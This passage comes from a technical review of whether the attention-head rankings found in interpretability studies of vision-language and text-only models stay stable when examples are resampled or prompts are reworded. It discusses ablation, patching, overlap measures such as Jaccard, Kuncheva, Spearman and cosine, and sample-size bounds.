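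In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating the group of 21 heads flipped the answers for 145 pictures. For about 124 of those pictures (85.5%), ablating any single head did not flip the answer, and the most effective head flipped only 9.4% of answers by itself. In PaliGemma 3B, the share that no single head could flip was 35.3%, or about 41 of 116 pictures. One of its eight heads, the seventh in layer 15, flipped 58.7% of answers alone. Although group ablation has a large effect in both models, ablating heads one at a time would be reasonably informative about PaliGemma 3B and very misleading about Qwen-VL 7B.

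Lietzow and colleagues describe this as compensation, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the heads' effects add up. Suppose the remembered answer leads by 2 and each of ten heads adds 0.3 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1.7 and the answer stays the same, while removing all ten takes it to −1 and flips the answer, without any head compensating for another. In the study, removing single heads reduced the lead by between 0.2 and 1.7, so the heads that flipped nothing were still contributing. Comparing the sum of these reductions with the reduction from removing the whole group would separate the two explanations. If the group's effect is larger than the sum, the heads were compensating for one another.

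### What a null result can mean

If intervening on a head flips no answers, the head may be irrelevant, have a backup, or contribute too little to change an answer alone. The experiment may also have been unable to detect an effect. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68 to 91% of the models' errors, the model would have answered correctly if some middle layer had been its last. To test whether this hidden answer affected the output, Zhang copied activations from runs the model got right into runs it got wrong, one head at a time, and counted how many errors became correct answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost none did. Zhang concludes that the middle layers contain the correct answer but do not cause the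 final one.

The size of the Qwen experiment is uncertain. Zhang reports 12,600 patched runs across 21 layers, 3 token positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs of runs, but those numbers multiply to 100,800, eight times as many. The range Zhang set out to search, layers 10 to 21, contains only 12 layers, and Lietzow and colleagues report that the model has 28 heads per layer. Those figures would give 50,400 runs. Zhang also reports both that no head flipped any answer and that one head flipped one answer out of 50. That discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, but the one in the run count matters because it makes it unclear which heads Zhang tested and on how many pairs.

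Even zero flips in 50 pairs is weak evidence about a single head, because the 95% confidence interval extends to a true flip rate of 7.1%. In Lietzow and colleagues' ablation of Qwen-VL 7B, the second most effective head flipped 7.1% of answers and the heads ranked below it flipped no more than that, although the group as a whole flipped most answers.

The choice of pairs is a more serious problem. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model wrongly says "no". Zhang took the replacement activations from a picture with the opposite correct answer, such as one without a chair, where the model rightly says "no". This was meant to prevent the patch from simply copying over the correct answer. But the model says "no" in both runs, so even patching a head that carries the answer would only supply another "no". The patches should therefore cause almost no flips to "yes", whether or not the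 heads matter and whether or not other heads can do the same job.

Patching one head (head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3-8B) did flip answers, correcting 26% of errors in one sample and 32% in a second, while patching a neighboring head corrected none. Zhang takes this as proof that the method can detect causal heads. However, random noise of the same size in the same place corrected 14% of errors, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the head rather than from the patch's contents.

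Redundancy can also be too easy an explanation for a null result. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for heads that make a chest X-ray model rely on annotations printed on the image. Ablating the leading candidate changed 5% of predictions, and did so no more often on annotated images than on normal ones. Ablating three candidates together changed 10%, which the paper interprets as confirmation that many heads encode the annotations redundantly. But the joint ablation also disrupted normal images at least as often as annotated ones, so nothing ties the larger effect to the annotations. The result is equally consistent with none of the three heads encoding them. A joint ablation supports redundancy only if it produces the specific effect that was missing from the single ablations.

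### What redundancy does to a ranking

When two heads are interchangeable, neither truly ranks higher. In the OR gate, both have a true coefficient of 0.75, so random variation in the 10,000 runs determines which comes first. If the cutoff falls between them, one analysis can list A and another B, even though neither analyst has made an error. Each list still contains a head that is sufficient for the answer.

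Removing heads one at a time produces the same ambiguity in another way. In some of the pruning studies that Kadem and Zheng describe, researchers removed the least important head, scored the rest again and repeated. A and B both start at 0, so the choice of which to remove first is arbitrary. The score of whichever head remains then rises to 1, making that head look indispensable.

Redundancy can also make a wrong result look stable. If either of two heads can do the job alone, single ablation gives both a score of zero on every sample of pictures, so both would wrongly appear unimportant however often the measurement was repeated. The regression corrects this error, but it has only one coefficient per head and no term for how two heads combine. Two interchangeable heads can therefore receive the same scores as two heads that contribute independently, and the ranking would not distinguish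 them. An evaluator who needs to know the effect of losing both heads has to remove both and measure it.

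## How is the stability of a head ranking measured?

To measure how stable a head ranking is, a researcher has to estimate the uncertainty in each head's score and then choose a way to compare the rankings from repeated measurements. The choice matters because the common measures can give completely different results for the same two rankings.

### Each score is an estimate

A head's effect varies from picture to picture. Patching it may move the answer a long way for a blue strawberry and hardly at all for a purple banana. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the search for important components as a problem of statistical estimation. Let S(h, x, x′) be the effect of head h on input x with comparison input x′. The researcher wants its mean over the whole population of such pairs:

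μ_h = E[S(h, x, x′)]

Nobody can run every possible pair, so a study averages over a sample of n pairs and reports that average as its estimate of μ_h. If σ_h is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs, two quantities describe the uncertainty:

coefficient of variation = σ_h / |μ_h|

standard error = σ_h / √n

The coefficient of variation measures how much the head's effect varies between examples, relative to its mean, and more data does not reduce it. The standard error measures how far the reported average typically falls from μ_h, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

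Suppose one head has a mean effect of 0.50 and another has 0.45, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 pictures, each mean has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker head ranks above the stronger one in about 24% of samples. With 400 pictures, the standard errors halve and the weaker head ranks higher in about 8% of samples.

A ranking by mean effect can also miss an important head. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the pictures and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, so it ranks at the bottom even though it changes the logit difference on every picture.

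The standard error reflects only the uncertainty from sampling examples from a given population, which the researcher must define. In the strawberry study, that population includes only pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly. A different wording or comparison input changes μ_h itself. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish variance, which comes from the sample, from robustness, which concerns the choice of intervention and analysis settings.

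Researchers often use the bootstrap to measure how much a ranking varies. They draw n examples with replacement from the original n, rank the heads again, and repeat. If they have stored each head's exact score on each example, this requires no further runs of the model. They then compare every pair of rankings (4,950 pairs for a hundred resamples) and average the results.

### Counting shared heads

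Many studies work with a top-k set rather than the full ranking. *Gaze Heads* (2026), for example, intervenes on the top 100 heads to make a VLM describe a chosen part of an image. The simplest way to compare two such sets is to count the heads they share, r. The Jaccard index divides this by the number of heads that appear in either set:

J = r / (2k − r)

Two top-100 sets that share 50 heads have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33. In general, two top-k sets with a Jaccard index of J share r = 2kJ / (1 + J) heads. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to about 89 shared heads out of 100.

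Some overlap occurs by chance. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, shows that two random sets of k items out of N share k²/N on average. In a model with 1,152 heads, that is 8.7 heads for two top-100 sets and 0.35 for two top-20 sets. In PaliGemma 3B, which has only 208 heads, two random sets of 100 would share 48. Kuncheva's index corrects for this:

K = (r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

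It is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. The correction makes a large difference when k is a large share of all heads, as these values for top-100 sets show:

| Shared heads | Jaccard index | Kuncheva's index, 1,152 heads | Kuncheva's index, 208 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 67 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

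Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 stability measures against five desirable properties, and none had all five. The Jaccard index lacks only the correction for chance. Their own measure equals Kuncheva's when all sets have the same size, but it also handles sets of different sizes and has a confidence interval. They adopt a scale on which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. Sharing 50 heads out of 100 would then be intermediate in the larger model and poor in PaliGemma 3B. They also warn that, with so many measures available, researchers may choose whichever one makes their method look most stable.

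Above-chance overlap is weak evidence of stability, especially when there are many components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared circuits that different defensible analysis settings produced for one task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit is a subset of the model's 32,491 connections between components. The circuits' average Jaccard index was 0.14, which Mahale puts at about 45 times chance while noting that this is not evidence of much. The factor of 45 is too high because it uses the chance level for circuits of 200 connections. About 7% of the pairs compare two circuits of 10,000 connections each, which would have a Jaccard index of 0.18 by chance. Those pairs alone raise the average chance level enough to reduce the factor to about 10 at most.

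The formula k²/N also assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list. Suppose a method always picks heads from the same 12 layers of a model that has 36 layers with 32 heads each. If the choice within those layers were random, two lists of 100 heads would share 26 on average, instead of the 8.7 given by the formula. Random heads from the same layers are therefore a fairer comparison.

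### Comparing whole rankings and score vectors

Counting shared heads ignores their order and the size of their effects. Spearman's rank correlation uses the full order of all N heads. If d_h is the difference between head h's ranks in the two rankings, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ_h d_h² / (N(N² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that the average correlation among many rankings depends only on how much a head's rank varies on average, with every head weighted equally. Most heads in a large model have effects near zero, so the result mostly reflects how much the ranks of those heads vary.

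Spearman's correlation can therefore understate or overstate the stability of the top heads. Suppose the top 20 of a model's 1,152 heads come out in the same order every time, while the other 1,132 have no real effect and fall in random order. The correlation is then only about 0.05, although the top-20 set is perfectly stable. If instead the top 20 swap places with the next 20 and everything else stays the same, the two top-20 sets share no heads, but the correlation is 0.9999. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, object to Spearman's correlation for this reason and propose a measure that gives more weight to differences at the top.

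Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves. If a_h and b_h are head h's scores in two samples, it is

cos = Σ_h a_h b_h / √(Σ_h a_h² · Σ_h b_h²)

The largest scores dominate this sum. Here is a small invented example with five heads:

| Head | Mean effect, first sample | Mean effect, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.4 |

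The cosine similarity is nearly perfect, at 25.2/25.3 or 0.996, because head A's score is so large that the other four barely affect the result. The order of those four is completely reversed in the second sample. The top three are A, B and C in the first sample and A, E and D in the second, so they share only one head and their Jaccard index is 0.2. Spearman's correlation across all five heads is exactly 0.

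Even without head A, the cosine is 0.67. Scores that are all positive give a positive cosine whatever their order, so the chance level is above zero. A researcher can find it by shuffling one sample's scores among the heads and recalculating the cosine.

The low Jaccard index also doesn't show that head A, which accounts for most of the total effect, is equally strong in both samples. Someone who only wants to know which head matters most therefore has a stable answer. PaliGemma 3B, which has one dominant head, may be a model of this kind. Reporting a cosine together with a chance-corrected overlap would show both that the top head is stable and that the rest are not.

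### Comparing what the heads do

Two sets with few heads in common may still do the same job, as interchangeable heads do. To find out, a researcher can ablate each set in turn and compare the effects. Similar averages are not enough, because the two ablations may affect different examples. Suppose each of them flips 70% of answers. If there is no relation between which answers they flip, they will still agree on 58% of examples (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

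κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Studies of text-only models have reached opposite conclusions about whether different circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small models trained to use two separate rules.

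In Mahale's study, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, meaning that almost all of this agreement was what chance would produce. One reason for the contrast may be that Mahale varied the analysis method, while Makou and colleagues kept it fixed and varied the input. Another possible reason is that Mahale's least accurate circuits were right only about half the time, and circuits close to guessing will not consistently get the same examples right. But guessing cannot fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even for circuit sizes with 95% accuracy.

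Functional comparisons also need random heads as a control. Kadir and Sonntag tested whether sets of visual heads could steer a VLM toward a chosen part of an image, using the same intervention strength as earlier work. No selected set did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set whose removal hurt the model most scored 0.148, and its random counterparts averaged 0.147. Two sets that steer equally well may therefore have nothing in common beyond their layers.

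Comparing whole heads is also coarse, because ablating or restoring a head affects all of its connections at once. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only those in the circuit, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Agreement between two sets of heads therefore does not show that the model uses the same connections in both cases.

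### Noise and non-identifiability

Rankings can differ because the sample is too small. More data reduces this estimation noise, and a better estimator can too. Wu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, a more principled way of estimating effects made circuits from different samples overlap at least as much as before, and often more.

Non-identifiability means that several explanations satisfy the same criteria equally well, however much data there is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to test every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output without error.

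Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, answering one question requires going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate name, here "Simba". In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate name. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate name.

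More examples would not remove these alternatives, because Yavuz had already tested every subset on the question at hand. However, Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits and did not check them by having the model write out its answer. Yavuz also studied neurons in text-only models, so the results do not show how common such alternatives are among the attention heads of a VLM.

Méloux and colleagues stress that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Noise can also make a ranking unstable. Repeating the ranking on larger and larger samples can help distinguish the two. If noise is the problem, the overlap between top-k sets should rise toward 1. It will stay below 1 if the cutoff falls between two interchangeable heads with exactly equal mean effects.

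Near-ties are harder to diagnose because they can look permanent at any realistic sample size. If two heads' mean effects differ by 0.005 and each head has a standard deviation of 0.5, ranking them correctly 98% of the time takes about 80,000 pictures, again assuming independent errors.

A ranking can also be perfectly stable even when the explanation is not unique. Each head's mean effect is fixed, so with enough data the same heads will rank highest every time, barring exact ties. Another set of heads might produce the same answers but never appear among the top heads because its members score slightly lower, and no measure of overlap can detect that set.

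## Do the same heads come out when the test examples are resampled?

In VLMs, mostly the same heads come out when researchers resample the test examples, though the evidence so far is limited. The finer circuits extracted from text-only models change much more from sample to sample. The two results come from different methods and tests, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Three kinds of sampling noise

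Two measurements can differ even when the model, task, wording and intervention stay the same. One reason is example noise, the sampling error that comes from testing some pictures and not others, and only testing more examples reduces it.

Method noise comes from random choices inside the scoring procedure. The regression by Kim and colleagues depends on which heads each run ablates, so another 10,000 random runs would give slightly different coefficients. For a model with 1,024 heads, ordinary regression theory and the explained variance they report imply that the standard error of one head's coefficient is roughly 11 to 21% of the size of a typical coefficient. Averaging over 200 pictures makes that error 14 times smaller, so method noise should matter little in their overall ranking.

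More computation reduces method noise without new examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in image-recognition models, using 1,000 random deletion masks for each circuit. Forty runs with different random seeds, on each of 100 image classes, produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Even in the ten least stable classes, every pair of runs had an index above 0.95.

Seeds control different things in different studies, so variation across seeds can reflect different kinds of noise. In Mahale's circuit study, the seed determines which prompts are sampled, so differences between seeds are example noise. In *Certified Circuits*, the seed controls the masks, so agreement across seeds does not show that new pictures would give the same circuit.

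Answer noise arises when the model samples its answer at random from its token probabilities. If ablating a head lowers the probability of "red" from 70% to 60%, a researcher who reads the probabilities sees a difference of exactly 10 percentage points. A researcher who instead samples 100 answers with the head intact and 100 with it ablated, one per picture, estimates the difference with a standard error of about 7 points, which could easily hide the effect.

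Reading the probabilities, or the logits behind them, therefore removes all answer noise. Kim and colleagues ask for a one-word answer so they can do this. Kadir and Sonntag label the possible answers A to D, read the probabilities of those four letters from a single run, and rescale them to add up to 1. They point out that the released code for *Gaze Heads* instead has a language model judge free-text answers, and that the judge must choose one of the panels in the picture. Using a judge can add further noise and errors.

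The drawback is that the first token has to identify the answer, which it does for colors and multiple-choice letters but not for captions or radiology reports. For those, an evaluator has to generate several answers per picture, with and without the head, and average the results.

### Unstable circuits in text-only models

Méloux and colleagues ran the most systematic test of noise from the choice of examples. They tested three small language models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) on three tasks. In the first, the model works out who receives an object in a short story with two names. In the second, it chooses a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun. In the third, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45. For each task, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and repeated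 the whole circuit search on each one.

They also calculated the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small, prompt by prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts makes this variation less serious. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean. A gradient estimate whose standard deviation equals its mean needs 400 prompts for the same precision. Most of the instability arises at the next step, when connections are selected for the circuit. When many connections score close to the cutoff, errors of a few percent determine which ones are included.

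Across all models and tasks, the average Jaccard index between two circuits from different resamples was 0.561, well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest as a minimum. This average combines very different cases. In the table, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
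| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is weak evidence of stability, because nearly all the circuits reported for that case consist of a single connection. Without that case, the average score falls to 0.50.

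The low scores also need careful interpretation. In four of the eight cases, the circuit disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs or more. Such a circuit does not explain the model's behavior, so its instability is weak evidence about whether a good explanation would be stable. Some of these circuits are also tiny. For the recipient task in the instruction-tuned Llama, different settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75. The most informative case is GPT-2 small on the recipient task, where the circuits have about 20 connections and mostly reproduce the model's output. An index of 0.67 means that two of these circuits share about 16 connections.

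When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling the original one, the average Jaccard index rose to 0.790, which is hard to reconcile with the bootstrap average of 0.561. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the two tests should give similar results if the datasets are similar in size and kind. The circuits from the new datasets were also much better. For Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the error fell from 66% to 15%. Méloux and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual connections. It could also mean that something about the original datasets made the bootstrap results unusually poor, in which case 0.561 overstates how much circuits vary with the choice of examples in this kind of analysis.

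### A less noisy gradient estimate

Some of the instability comes from the method of estimation, and a better method can remove it. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits mainly with EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching. It moves the input from the comparison version to the original in many small steps and measures the gradient at each one. A component's score is then

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient over the steps)

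Wu and colleagues object that a component's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that took place in the same step:

CEAP score = Σ_steps (change in activation in that step × gradient in that step)

In an example from their proof, EAP-IG ranks component A above component B although B has the larger effect, while CEAP ranks them correctly. The input moves in three equal steps. A's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The large rise in the middle has no effect on the output, so A's true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. B's activation rises by 1 in every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and both methods score it correctly.

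Wu and colleagues compared the methods in four text-only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the roughly 10,000 available for each task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs, separately for each sentence pattern. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and the two methods took the same amount of computation.

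However, they did not consistently reproduce the model's behavior better, so a method can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Wu and colleagues note that a method could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task, so they also checked that their circuits perform the task.

An evaluator who only needs scores for heads can often avoid the gradient problem altogether by patching each head exactly.

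### More stable heads in VLMs

Lietzow and colleagues used exact patching in the strawberry study, and the heads they selected changed little when some pictures were left out. They divided each model's usable pictures into five parts, left out one part at a time, and selected the promoting heads again from the rest. This gave 25 new selections across five models. In 19 of them, the promoting heads were exactly the same as with all the pictures, and the Jaccard index never fell below 0.88.

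They also repeated the whole analysis on pictures from WHOOPS!, a set of synthetic images that defy common sense. Each picture again came with two questions, one about what is "here" and one about what is "generally" the case. For a snowplow clearing sand, the competing answers are "sand" and "snow". A picture was usable for a model only if the model gave different answers to the two questions, which left between 17 and 33 of 42 pictures per model.

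| Model | Promoting heads | Identical sets, of 5 | Lowest Jaccard index | Found again on WHOOPS! | Promoting heads on WHOOPS! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 4 | 0.90 | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 4 | 0.95 | 19 | 23 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 1 | 0.88 | 20 | 26 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 7 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 5 | 1.00 | 12 | 14 |

The six selections that differed did so by one to three heads. Lietzow and colleagues select heads more than 2 standard deviations from the center, and every head that was added or dropped was between 1.9 and 2.4 standard deviations away. Heads with larger effects were selected every time.

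Lietzow and colleagues attribute LLaVA-NeXT's last-place result to its larger set of heads, which can include more borderline cases. The number of pictures does not explain the result, because Qwen-VL 3B did much better with only 73 usable pictures than LLaVA-NeXT did with 80.

WHOOPS! is the more demanding test because it replaces the pictures entirely and is not limited to colors. Of the 74 promoting heads, 66 (89%) were recovered on it. But this figure does not account for the heads that appeared only on WHOOPS!, where the lists were longer in four of the five models. If every recovered head was again a promoting head, the Jaccard index between the two lists is 0.57 for Qwen-VL 3B, 0.67 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.76 for Qwen-VL 7B, 0.86 for PaliGemma 10B and 0.88 for PaliGemma 3B. Only the two PaliGemma models would pass the threshold of 0.8. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random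 lists of these lengths would share less than one head on average in every model.

The suppressing heads were less stable. WHOOPS! recovered 26 of 35, and only 1 of 2 in PaliGemma 3B.

Ablating the selected heads also had a similar, though weaker, effect on the new pictures. Ablating the promoting heads selected on WHOOPS! changed 38 to 59% of the answers about what is generally the case and 4 to 14% of the answers about the picture. With so few pictures, the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT (p = 0.227), but it was in the other four models. This shows that the procedure finds heads with a similar role on new pictures, but it does not test the original list directly, because the researchers ablated the newly selected heads.

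WHOOPS! does not settle whether the heads respond to the conflict or only to the wording, because its questions also contrast what is "here" with what is usual.

Two other results are consistent with fairly stable head scores. Kadir and Sonntag's ranking by attention, which is not a causal score, barely changed between two halves of their data. Zhang used 50 new pairs of runs to retest the one head of InternVL3-8B that had stood out, and its effect was about as strong as before. That is mildly reassuring, because a head picked for its high score in one sample tends to score lower in the next. But a stable score for one head does not show that the ranking of heads is stable.

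Resampling the same collection also cannot show whether the ranking would change with a different collection. Kim and colleagues found that VLMs use similar heads for objects with similar meanings, and that an object's meaning matters more than whether it appears in a photograph, a sketch or clip art. A ranking based mostly on animals might therefore remain stable across bootstrap resamples and still differ from a ranking based on vehicles. WHOOPS! partly reduces this problem because its pictures cover several kinds of conflict.

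### Why the two sets of results differ

This is partly because heads are coarser than connections. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 connections, because every head can pass information to many later components. The same head may matter in two samples, but through different connections. The circuit then changes while a list of heads would stay the same.

The scores also differ. Lietzow and colleagues measured each effect by patching the head, whereas Méloux and colleagues based their circuits on gradient estimates, which varied much more relative to their mean.

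Leaving out one fifth of the pictures is also a much gentler disturbance than a bootstrap. If SE is the standard error of a head's average effect, the typical differences are:

| Comparison | Typical difference in a head's average |
|---|---|
| Four fifths of the data against all of it | 0.5 SE |
| One bootstrap resample against the original data | 1 SE |
| Two bootstrap resamples against each other | 1.4 SE |

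Lietzow and colleagues made the comparison in the first row, and Méloux and colleagues made the one in the last. The disturbance was therefore almost three times as large in the bootstrap study, even before counting any differences between the models or methods. In the fold test, heads up to 0.4 standard deviations above the cutoff dropped out or came in. In a bootstrap, heads considerably further from the cutoff would probably do so too, so 19 in 25 is not comparable with an average Jaccard index of 0.561.

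No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. An experiment on a text-only model suggests that scoring heads with real interventions does not guarantee a stable list. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each either B or C, and they measured how the number of Bs affects the model's preference between two unrelated answer words. They shortlisted heads by how directly each one contributes to that preference, tested the shortlist by intervention, and then built a set of at most 12 heads, adding one at a time.

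They repeated the selection with five random seeds for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. In each of the three fixed orderings, such as all the Bs first, all five seeds selected the same set of heads, which contained 1, 3 or 12 heads depending on the ordering. A fixed count and a fixed order allow only one prompt, so every seed gave the model the same input. Li and colleagues caution that the agreement does not test stability over new prompts.

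The random ordering does test this, because each seed shuffles the symbols differently. The three sets the paper lists contain 8, 7 and 6 heads, and their pairwise Jaccard indices are 0.67, 0.56 and 0.86. These are close to the range Méloux and colleagues found for connections.

The sets again differ in their borderline heads, but five heads appear in all three. Ablating the selected heads also removed a similar share of the effect across the five seeds, averaging 87% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Building a set one head at a time may add to the differences, since an early choice affects which head looks most useful next. Because the lists are so short, replacing a single head also changes the index a lot.

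### How many examples are enough?

Li and colleagues derive a condition under which a sample is certain enough to return the right top-k list. It compares the error in the scores with the gap between the last head on the list and the first one off it. For N heads and n independent examples, the list is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

gap > 2ν · √(2 · ln(2N/δ) / n)

Here ν measures how much a head's effect varies between examples. For a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation. The proof covers the scores used to make the shortlist, but the same argument works for any score averaged over independent examples.

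For a 5% risk of error, the gap would have to be at least 0.63ν for Qwen-VL 7B, with 784 heads and 212 usable pictures, and more than ν for Qwen-VL 3B, with 576 heads and 73 pictures. Few rankings have such a wide gap at the cutoff. The condition is deliberately cautious because it protects against the worst error among all the heads at once. A list can be stable without meeting it, but the condition shows that samples of this size cannot guarantee a correct list when the scores near the cutoff are close together.

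The formula also helps explain why connections are less stable than heads. When thousands of small effects lie close together near the cutoff, the gap shrinks. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap takes four times as many pictures. The number of components matters less because it appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 784 heads to 32,491 connections widens the required gap by just 17%.

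Instead of relying on this formula, a study like the one by Lietzow and colleagues could run a full bootstrap on its patching scores. This would put VLM heads and text-model circuits on the same scale. It would also show the share of resamples in which each head makes the list, separating heads that always appear from those that depend on which examples are drawn.

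## Do the same heads come out when the prompt is reworded?

It depends on how much of the prompt changes. When researchers reworded one simple question to a VLM, the head scores hardly changed. But a text-only model used almost entirely different connections for prompts with different sentence patterns, although they all tested the same grammatical rule. Changing the question itself can also replace most of the heads that attend to the relevant part of an image.

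### Three ways to change a prompt

Take the question "What color is this strawberry?" An evaluator could change it in three ways:

- **A paraphrase** makes the same request in other words, as in "Name the color of this strawberry." The correct answer and its form stay the same.
- **A new template** puts the request into a different sentence pattern, such as "The color of this strawberry is" or a list of lettered options. The model needs the same fact, but it may need other steps to deliver it. With lettered options, it also has to match the color to a letter.
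- **A different question** asks for something else about the same image, such as "How many strawberries are there?"

Paraphrases and new templates overlap, since "Name the color" also has a different construction from "What color is". Whether the same heads come out probably depends on whether the same information still has to reach the same position and produce the same word.

If a model uses certain heads to read colors, those heads should score high under every paraphrase and template of a color question. If they all score equally high when the question is about the number of strawberries, they probably carry image information in general rather than color in particular.

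### Nine wordings of one question

Kim and colleagues tested paraphrases in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their original prompt was "What is the main object in the image? Please answer with a single word." They had ChatGPT write nine alternatives, scored the heads on 40 samples for each, and calculated the cosine similarity between the new scores and the original ones.

| New wording | Cosine with the original |
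|---|---|
| Identify the primary subject in this picture with a single word. | 0.97 |
| Please specify the key item in this image using one word only. | 0.96 |
| Please give me the main subject in this picture, stated in a single word. | 0.97 |
| Provide a one-word term for the principal object depicted here. | 0.96 |
| In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo? | 0.91 |
| Name the primary element in the photo, limiting your answer to one word. | 0.94 |
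| Which single word best describes the main subject of this picture? | 0.94 |
| Using a single word, name the object that stands out the most in this image. | 0.93 |
| Offer the primary object's name from the picture, restricted to a single word. | 0.94 |

The average is 0.95. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model uses its heads according to the task's meaning, not the exact wording.

The cosines may fall short of 1 partly because the random ablations add noise. Kim and colleagues report a spread for each cosine, which suggests that they compared images one at a time. In that case, the random ablations alone would limit the cosine to about 0.97, and the results for the best wordings would be indistinguishable from a rerun of the original wording.

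The scores could still vary more between wordings than the table shows. A cosine can stay high while the lower-ranked heads change places, and the table compares each new wording only with the original. The two wordings with the lowest cosines, 0.91 and 0.93, could differ more from each other than either does from the original. Their cosine with each other would be about 0.85 if their departures from the original are unrelated, and it could be as low as 0.69 given the reported figures.

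The setup also makes stable scores more likely. All ten prompts ask for a one-word name and end with the same tokens, which open the model's turn. In this model, those tokens receive nearly all the image information. The ablation leaves every head able to read the text, so the scores don't measure any contribution from interpreting the question. The experiment therefore shows that the route from the image to the answer is stable under paraphrase, but the heads that process the question might still vary a great deal.

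The conclusion that heads follow the task also requires their scores to change when the task does. Kim and colleagues did not compare their scores with those for a different question, such as the object's color. If that comparison also gave a cosine of 0.95, the scores would reflect heads that carry image information in general, not heads specific to naming objects. Computing time may explain the narrow scope, since the nine alternatives alone would have taken around 290 GPU hours.

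### Paraphrases in text-only models

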